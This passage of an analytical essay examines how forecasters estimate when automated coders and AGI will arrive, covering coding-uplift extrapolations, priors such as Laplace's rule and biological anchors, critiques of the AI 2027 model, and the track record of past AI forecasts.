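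Some forecasters prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, to time horizons. Coding uplift is harder to measure, but it comes from actual work, and these forecasters have a better idea of the level an Automated Coder needs.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results first but acknowledged that they could have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had seen the output of a simple uplift model before he chose his inputs. The methods also extend the progress of the same AI systems, so one unexpected obstacle could make all three dates too early.

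### The uplift calculation

In his simple version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers 2x as fast in August 2026, that *uplift minus one* doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. He subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means no help.

number of doublings = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25

time to the milestone = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

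That gives May 2028. The critic who counted mistakes twice would start from 1.25x instead of 2x. Uplift minus one would then be a quarter as large, which would add two doublings and wrongly move the date ten months later.

None of the inputs is certain. A METR study found an uplift from AI of only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4x on average. The forecast date is May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2x and September 2027 with 4x. The target matters less, since using the full model's typical figure of 32x adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's date.

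Kokotajlo estimated the doubling time partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. After correcting for a model that was unusually far ahead of the company's trend, the forecasters estimated a doubling time of three and a half months. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't change the doubling time if they always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor. Kokotajlo settled on five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

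A critic can put a missing ability into this calculation in several ways:

| How the limitation enters | Time from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| The trend already includes it | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Slower rate: uplift minus one doubles every 10 months | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| Delay: one missing ability adds 18 months at the end | 39 months | Late 2029 |
| Ceiling: uplift levels off at 10x | Never | Never on these methods |

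The slower rate and the delay lead to similar dates, but a forecaster would learn about them at different times. By June 2027, ten months after the forecast, uplift would be 5x on Kokotajlo's trend and 3x at the slower rate. It would also be 5x with a delay at the end or an abrupt ceiling at 10x. An abrupt ceiling wouldn't affect uplift until about December 2027, only five months before the predicted milestone. An unbroken trend is therefore good evidence against a slower rate but much weaker evidence against a ceiling, unless the ceiling would slow growth gradually.

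A forecaster who thinks a ceiling is possible but unlikely doesn't have to push back every date in her forecast. If she gives a 20% chance to a ceiling lasting decades, and otherwise agrees with Kokotajlo's median, her probability of an Automated Coder by May 2028 falls from 50% to 40%. Her probability that the Automated Coder takes decades rises proportionally much more.

The forecasters also adjusted the full model's results by hand. Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, because he thought the model's figures were too confident. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the model behind *AI 2027*. That model put a similar milestone in December 2028, while his own median was 2030, and in August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.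 This doesn't count failures twice, because he was allowing for errors in the model, not known weaknesses in AI.

Unknown errors can also make a model predict progress that is too slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared in November, though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.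 Lifland now expected automated researchers, a harder milestone than automated coders, in 2027, so the old model's forecast of December 2028 no longer looked too early.

### Continual learning

Patel's main example of an ability that the trend may not cover is learning on the job. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Coding tools try to get around this by summarising long sessions for the model to continue from, but Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. He thought that if all other progress stopped, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

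METR's time horizon can't measure how much it matters that models don't learn on the job as people do. The people who set the human times are new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so they haven't had six months to learn the job either. Horizons grew from five hours to about a week in 2026, which shows that models can do much longer self-contained tasks without that kind of learning. This growth is little evidence of whether they could replace an experienced employee.

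Uplift is more informative, because programmers at AI companies use the models in jobs that require a lot of background knowledge. If a model has to relearn a project every morning, the engineers lose time and uplift is lower. The rapid growth in uplift in Anthropic's surveys suggests that forgetting hadn't become the main obstacle in programming by April 2026. But programming is a special case under Patel's argument. He expects written summaries to work better there than elsewhere, because so much of a programmer's work is already text.

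80,000 Hours saw little visible progress on continual learning in 2025 and noted that models still stop improving soon after they start a job. Greenblatt thinks current methods differ from human learning only in degree. He says people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well and adjusting, and AI could do the same through reinforcement learning. AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs more examples, but it is improving at both. If he is right, forecasters can account for the limitation by using a slower rate. Kokotajlo also expects a gradual solution, starting with companies retraining a model on its recent work weekly, then daily.

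An uplift-based forecast of an Automated Coder therefore already accounts for most of this weakness, but a forecast of AGI that can do every desk job does so only if the forecaster added time for jobs where the important knowledge is harder to write down.

### Work that a computer can't check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each of a model's many attempts, as it can in mathematics and programming. Ord points out that most work can't be checked this way. For example, an AI learning by this method might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it could run a profitable one.

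In early 2025 many people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would make models better at everything else. 80,000 Hours reports that this mostly didn't happen. The new models reasoned much better but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event, and a senior employee at an AI company said the disappointment had lengthened his timeline. Models became better at working independently around the start of 2026, but 80,000 Hours attributes any such gains to training on those tasks directly.

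METR's November results show the same gap between programming and judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They could complete week-long programming tasks, so their trouble with judgement can't simply be a lack of general ability.

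METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic has a similar limitation. It comes from an index that combines many tests, most of which had clear goals and checkable results, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast under other assumptions about how hard the questions were. If AI improved more slowly at work that a computer can't check, the index would mostly miss the difference.

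There is some evidence that time horizons in other kinds of work follow a similar trend but are shorter. METR found exponential growth in several other domains, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose models' horizon in some field is a thousand times shorter than in programming. That is ten doublings, or three years at the current rate, so the field would reach the milestone three years after programming if both improved equally fast. If the field's doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be more than six years, because the initial gap alone would take six years to close and would widen before programming reached the milestone. METR's other domains also need tasks that someone can score, so they may leave out the hardest work.

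### Research judgement

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing worthwhile experiments and interpreting their results. It matters most for forecasts that go beyond the Automated Coder, because a company could automate all its programming and still need people to decide what to build. If programming took up 60% of the work in AI research and became instant, the other 40% would still take as long as before, so research would go only 2.5 times as fast. 80,000 Hours made this argument about bottlenecks and added that improvements become harder to find over time, so a company might need a lot of AI help just to maintain its pace. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is evidence that AI help now more than makes up for this growing difficulty.

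The August update reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an Australian organisation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. In November, Lifland and colleagues extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line. Assuming no further acceleration, they projected that AI would reach the research taste of their automated researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. If P-Zero's result holds for research in general, AI's research judgement isn't far behind its programming ability.

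But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, while METR's staff had to judge whether a proposed test was useful. Both results could be right if models have good judgement mainly on tasks with answers that can be checked. A forecaster who relies on P-Zero's result should expect AI-designed tests to become useful soon. If METR's staff are still rejecting all of them after several more doublings of the time horizon, the straight-line forecast will have missed a limitation.

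### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

A forecaster can say that a trend already reflects a failure only if the forecast came from data rather than her own judgement. In 2025 titotal argued that the timelines model behind *AI 2027* didn't have enough data to support it. The model extended METR's trend but gave a large weight to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls putting 45% on this kind of growth, 45% on ordinary exponential growth and 10% on something slower.

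The shape of the curve makes a big difference. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total for infinitely many doublings is then

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

so the curve reaches every horizon, however long, within 50 months. A thousandfold increase takes about 33 months, against 50 months with ordinary exponential growth. A millionfold increase takes 44 months instead of 100. On the faster curve, it hardly matters where the model starts or which horizon an Automated Coder needs, because the assumption about shape largely determines the date.

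titotal objected that the data gave little support for this curve and that the forecasters had chosen its exact form arbitrarily. Lifland admits that the choice was fairly arbitrary. He thinks growth has to become superexponential eventually, because an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. He also expects the step from a 100-year task to a 500-year task to require fewer new skills than the step from one minute to five. These are reasonable arguments that the curve will bend at some point, but they don't show when. Lifland has acknowledged that without the bend, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much lower, though still above 10%.

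The two sides also disagreed about a possible ceiling on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. A fitted curve levelled off at a score of 0.5, and titotal criticised the forecasters for overriding such fits with their own estimates. The forecasters replied that reference solutions already scored 1.0, so there was no reason to treat 0.5 as the limit. They had the better argument, because a plateau in a fitted curve doesn't show a real ceiling if some solutions are known to score above it.

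Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of titotal's other points and paid a $500 bounty for them. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media didn't represent a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. One reader concluded that the forecasters had treated the technical details as free parameters and adjusted them to fit their intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to do this but granted that having so many free parameters was a reason for distrust.

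The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends using an imperfect model. Armies can't predict how a war will go but still base decisions on war games, and the forecasters recommend plans that would hold up under very different outcomes. That is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make a particular date more reliable. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model*, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point.

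### Which benchmark is the last

Ord objects more generally to extending trends. AI has repeatedly gone from poor to nearly perfect scores on a benchmark, and each time researchers have found another important ability that the benchmark didn't test. This may happen once more before AGI, or ten more times. Even if METR's trend continues exactly, he says, nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AGI. He gives the example of mathematicians, who once spent about half their time on calculations. Machines took over the calculations, and later much of the algebra, but people still had to choose the questions and invent new concepts.

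Lifland's interview gives an example of the problem. In 2024 Kokotajlo thought that, if trends continued, no existing benchmark would last beyond 2027, or perhaps even 2026. He was roughly right about how quickly models would outgrow those benchmarks. But METR has since added longer and more open-ended tests, and models that can do a week of programming still do badly on some of them.

The uplift method partly avoids Ord's objection. If programming requires an ability that no benchmark tests, engineers still lose time whenever the model lacks it, which lowers uplift. Forecasters therefore don't need a complete list of abilities to predict an Automated Coder, although their forecasts still depend on the missing abilities improving fast enough to keep uplift on its trend. AGI has no comparable measure yet. A forecaster could ask lawyers, managers and scientists how much faster AI makes them,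 but she would still have to guess how high the figure for each profession must go before AI can do the job alone.

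## How a prior over arrival dates can be miscalibrated

A forecaster who has no trend to extend as far as AGI still needs a prior. AGI has never arrived, so she has to base the prior on something other than its past frequency, such as how long people have tried to build it, how long similar projects took, or how much computing power it might need. Any of these can give her the wrong dates, or too narrow a range, even before she considers what current AI systems fail at.

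### A prior for something that has never happened

Suppose AI researchers have the same chance of building AGI every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases, if every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after *n* years without AGI the chance of building it in the next year is 1 / (*n* + 2). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this rule to AGI, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which is usually treated as the start of AI research. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 20% chance of it in the next 16. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

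Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance for the first year, *f*, using common sense and the history of other technologies. After *n* failed years,

chance for the next year = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2. Davidson's central choice for *f* is 1/300. By the start of 2026, 70 years had passed, so the chance for 2026 was 1/370. If the year ends without AGI, the chance for 2027 will be 1/371. The full formula divides *n* by another number, which controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually sets it to 1. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), where *f* is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 when this number is 1, but only to 1/110 when it is 10.

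Someone who chose 1/300 already expected a long wait, with even odds of success only after about 300 years, so seventy years of failure have little effect on their forecast. Davidson therefore argues that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. Under this method, a very low forecast must come mostly from a low *f*.

The table shows the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 for different choices of *f* and starting year. Davidson considers 2000 as an alternative start because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then.

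| First-year chance | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The choice of *f* matters far more than the starting year and is harder to justify. Davidson looked at 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects, which took a median of 75 years, at technologies that transformed work, and at famous mathematical conjectures. He calls the arguments from all three fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

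Instead of counting each year as one attempt to build AGI, a forecaster can count each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, or in the computing power used to train the largest system. Davidson tried both. Research and computing power were growing fast, so a single year contained many attempts. In 2021 his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% if he counted years, 8% if he counted research and 15% if he counted computing power. With a high *f* and a start in 2000, these rose to 12%, 25% and 28%. His overall estimate, which combines all three and allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036 (1% to 18% depending on the inputs) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%).

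Davidson describes his 8% estimate as reasonable for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort and computing power went into AI each year, and that AGI hadn't arrived. A critic who mentions the car wash question is telling this person something new, but AI's successes in mathematics would also be new to her. A forecaster who starts from that estimate can't lower it for what models get wrong without also raising it for what they can do.

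### What a quiet year does to a broad or a concentrated prior

Kokotajlo's forecast is much more concentrated. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord summarised it by US presidential term as a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later.

If the current term ends in January 2029 without arrival, the 28% drops out and the other figures are divided by the remaining 72%. The chance for the next term rises from 35% to 35 / 72, or about 49%. With Davidson's formula and an *f* of 1/300, the chance for the next term rises only from 1.055% to 1.064%. Three years without arrival would make Kokotajlo more confident about 2029 to 2032, which a critic may find perverse, but less optimistic overall, because his chance of arrival by January 2033 would fall from 63% to 49%.

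Years without AGI are also evidence about which prior was better. Someone who gave Kokotajlo's prior and Davidson's formula a 50% chance each of being right should lower Kokotajlo's to 42% after a term without AGI, because Kokotajlo gave that outcome a 72% chance and Davidson's formula gave it 99%. That is a small change given how much the two disagree. People will learn much more from what AI can do in 2029 than from the fact that AGI hasn't arrived.

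### One wrong number in biological anchors

In 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Her method, known as biological anchors, started from several guesses at how much computation AGI would take, most based on the human brain or evolution. She then calculated when developers would have that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

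Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in early 2026, concludes that most of the method held up but that one input was badly wrong. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 30% more useful every year. Later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%. Because of this and a smaller error about the growth of computing power, Cotra expected *effective* computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

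As a simplified example, suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as the largest model of 2020. Reaching that level would take about 22 years if effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms reduces the 22 years to 13. In 2025 John Crox put the newer data into a related model by Davidson, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

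Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of nearly 70% a year, but she used a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative system than on a narrow, well-defined problem. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

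Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so we can't yet say that Cotra's median date of 2052 was wrong, and the median expert on the LEAP panel still gives a date around then for a demanding version of AGI. But the growth rate she assumed was wrong, and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, suspected another mistake. He pointed out that Cotra had estimated how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although algorithms improve a great deal in 20 years.

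Besides having the wrong median, the forecast gave too narrow a range of dates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research noticed in 2022 that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. If she had given equal odds to 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth, the simplified calculation would have put half of the probability near 2032 and half near 2042. This would have reflected her uncertainty about algorithms without making early dates look so unlikely.

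### Obstacles and breakthroughs that forecasters left out

Forecasters can also go wrong by leaving out a relevant factor. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI for 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it. He left out training, which takes vastly more computation than running the system does in modern AI. He had little reason to expect this in 1988, when people mostly wrote a program and ran it. Yudkowsky objects more broadly that Moravec could plot the growth of computing power but not the growth of knowledge about how to use it, and the date depends on both.

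A forecast that doesn't account for a breakthrough will be too late. Yudkowsky recalls someone who argued, in about 2006, that AGI was far away because evolution had needed around 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. That number would matter if researchers had to repeat evolution, but they soon found a way to train large neural networks with far less computation.

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had made the same mistake. Her rate of algorithmic progress implied that the methods of 2006 could reproduce the AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. But in 2006 researchers could barely train a network more than a few layers deep, and extra computing power didn't help much. He expected methods to change that much again well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such change had happened by early 2026 and that existing methods had improved faster than Cotra expected. Yudkowsky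 was right that her dates looked too late, but so far not for the reason he emphasised.

Forecasters can't list every obstacle or breakthrough in advance. Lifland moves his dates later in case his model contains mistakes, which is reasonable if he thinks he is more likely to have missed obstacles than breakthroughs. Cotra also moved her dates later, and this made her forecast worse.

### Copied forecasts

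Many people who give a date for AGI have taken it from someone else. In October 2022, Clarke asked 91 users of two online forums whose views on timelines they relied on most (*Deference on AI timelines*, 2023). They most often named themselves and Cotra. Cotra's mistake about algorithms therefore affected other people's forecasts as well as her own, and people who heard similar dates from several sources may have taken the agreement as confirmation.

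Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and treats each expert's prediction of an early date as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Five experts who reached that view independently would raise her estimate to 89%. If four of them copied the fifth, she should count their predictions as one, which raises her estimate only to 33%.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests the easy remedy of naming the people you rely on whenever you give a date, and asking others how they arrived at theirs. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* expresses unease about publishing probabilities at all, partly because they seem to encourage this kind of copying. But if forecasts stay private, nobody can check them later.

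Forecasters can also copy the consensus without noticing. Davidson says that he sometimes adjusted his inputs until they gave a reasonable chance of AGI by a given year. That is a sensible check on strange results, but if a forecaster's sense of what is reasonable comes from other people's dates, her agreement with them adds little evidence for those dates.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a broad distribution, mainly because experts disagree. In January 2025 Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that anyone with a narrow range has to assume that equally informed people are very unlikely to see things more clearly, even though such people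 do so about half the time. He adds that even forecasters famous for early or late dates usually have wide ranges. His own distribution has an 80% range of three to a hundred years, with about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years.

Applying his advice to the presidential-term example, with equal weight on Kokotajlo's prior and Davidson's formula, gives a 14% chance of arrival in the current term and 18% in the next. If the current term ends without arrival, the chance for the next one rises to 21%, a much smaller change than in Kokotajlo's forecast.

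One problem with Ord's argument is that some of the disagreement among forecasters isn't about dates. Amodei and Erdil were predicting different milestones, and the wording of a question can move survey answers by decades. Combining forecasts of different milestones gives a wider range of dates than is justified for either one. The number of people who hold a view is also a poor guide to how much weight it should get if many of them copied the same source.

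A broad distribution can also have a bad centre. In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines a critic who tells him to be humble and spread his probability widely around Moravec's estimate of 2010. He replies that an estimate can be too poor to use even as the middle of a wide range. For example, a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would centre a forecast on the year when computers could draw 20 watts, however wide the range.

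Ord's advice is best for people who can't judge the experts' arguments for themselves. Someone who has found a definite mistake in a forecast, such as Cotra's 30%, has good reason to give that forecast less weight, however well informed its author is.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Andrew Lohn thinks a single probability hides too much. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn asks readers to imagine that they have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The share of sides known to have a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls the *Belief* in a star. The share that could have one is 4/6, which Lohn calls the *Plausibility* of a star. Someone who has to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

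Lohn writes about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the method also works for dates. A forecaster divides 100 points between evidence for arrival by 2036, evidence against it, and what she doesn't know. Her probability is the points for, divided by the points for and against together. Two forecasters can both say 30% and mean very different things:

| | For | Against | Unknown | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
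|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed forecaster | 15 | 35 | 50 | 15% | 65% | 30% |
| Poorly informed forecaster | 3 | 7 | 90 | 3% | 93% | 30% |

Suppose a critic's argument moves 10 points from "unknown" to "against" for both forecasters. The well-informed one falls to 25% (15 out of 60) and the other to 15% (3 out of 20). A critic who knew only that both had said 30% couldn't have predicted this difference.

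The method also treats opinions based on the same evidence differently from independent ones. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts have Beliefs of 4.5% and 6% in a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is about 7.8% if they have separate evidence, but 5.2% if they have read the same articles.

Lohn admits that the various ways to combine such numbers give different answers, and that some lead to paradoxes. People also have less practice estimating Belief than probability, and a pair of numbers is harder to score than one. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for an outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is. Those two questions would also be useful in arguments about timelines.

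### When to move the dates and when to widen the range

If a critic's evidence shows that every path to the milestone requires more than the forecaster assumed, the forecaster should move the whole distribution later. If Moravec had learned in 1988 that AI would need a million times as much computing power as he thought, he should have moved his date about 20 years later, since computers were improving roughly a thousandfold per decade. He would have had no reason to become less certain about how fast computers improve.

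Evidence that an input is unreliable should widen the range of arrival dates instead. Suppose a forecaster assumes 3.6-fold annual growth in effective computation, and a critic shows that the rate could be anywhere from 2-fold to 10-fold. In the simplified calculation, her wait of 22 years becomes anything from 12 to 40 years. The range extends further on the late side, so her average date moves later, but she also has to give more probability to early dates.

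A newly found weakness in current models often gives a forecaster reason to lower her probability of AGI in the next few years and move most of what she removes to a long late tail. She should do this when AGI depends on fixing the weakness and nobody knows how long that will take. If AGI doesn't depend on fixing it, she should make neither change.

General doubts about forecasting affect people differently depending on their starting forecast. Someone like Kokotajlo, whose probability is concentrated in the next few years, can widen his range only by moving probability later, because AGI can't arrive in the past. Someone who accepted Cotra's original median of 2052 gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, and learning that her biological anchors model was unreliable should have raised that figure. Astral Codex Ten complains that many of the model's critics instead treated its flaws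 as a reason to stop worrying about AGI.

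## How accurate past forecasts of AI progress have been

Forecasters have answered hundreds of short-term questions about AI, from benchmark scores to company revenue. Enough of the correct answers are now known to show where the forecasts were wrong and in which direction.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

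| AI measure | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How much this counts against the superforecasters depends on whether the four results are independent evidence. If they were, multiplying the ratios of the probabilities the two groups gave to each result would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence. The ratio of the groups' average probabilities is only about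 2.5 to 1.

These forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well.

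Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also covers every subject in the tournament, so it doesn't show that the trend rule would have predicted the olympiad gold.

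### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would be able to do 32 things, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. He judged that 10 of the milestones had happened, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine by then. Their Brier score was 0.21. He had first calculated 0.19, but changed two verdicts after a reader persuaded him that AI had not yet beaten the best StarCraft players and that it could explain its own moves in a game.

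To look for bias, Levermore recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, which worsened it to 0.27. Dividing their expected times by 1.5 instead worsened it to 0.29, so their dates were about right on average.

The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore's method was a little unfair to the researchers, though, because it treated any probability between 10% and 50% as 10%.

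In his 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander also judged the 2016 answers to be unbiased. By his count, the researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one milestone, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, had not been reached by the date by which they were 90% sure it would be.

AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, mostly of different people, and the answers were much less accurate. Respondents expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but it had been good enough since 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

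Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 medians and none that came later. This comparison is lopsided because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. He also reports that eight of the nine arrived before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of arriving. This is better evidence, because only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early if the respondents were well calibrated.

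His explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, and give the same number whenever someone asks. The median milestone's date slipped by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. In 2016 those numbers happened to be about right. This matters for the claim that experts have already taken AI's failures into account. Respondents who didn't know that AI could already play poker hadn't taken its successes into account, and there is little reason to assume they had been more careful about its failures.

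### Metaculus's questions about AI

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasters. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Overall the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

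The analyst who scored the forecasts for Open Philanthropy sees several problems with concluding that AI gets better at tests faster than people expect and affects the world more slowly than they expect. This is the analyst's personal view, not Open Philanthropy's. Some of the computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the paper counts may have depended on the timing of conferences. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

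Metaculus's forecasts about AI were only modestly informative. They scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly. Forecasts about two years ahead did no worse than forecasts less than a year ahead. The gap between AI questions and questions overall was smaller for yes-or-no questions. Alexander reports that Metaculus beat Laplace's rule by 1.25 points across 1,373 of these questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. AI may be unusually hard to forecast, but Metaculus may also have asked harder questions about it.

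### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them had some experience in AI. Epoch AI published the survey's results.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
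| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores far more accurately than the tournament's forecasters had. But they were forecasting only a year ahead, and some had seen OpenAI's o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% just after the survey opened.

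The forecasters' biggest error on a benchmark was on Cybench, where they underestimated the score by 20 points. Epoch AI concludes from their explanations that many wrote about how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. But the score of 35% already reflected this difficulty, so some of them may have counted it twice. Others expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking.

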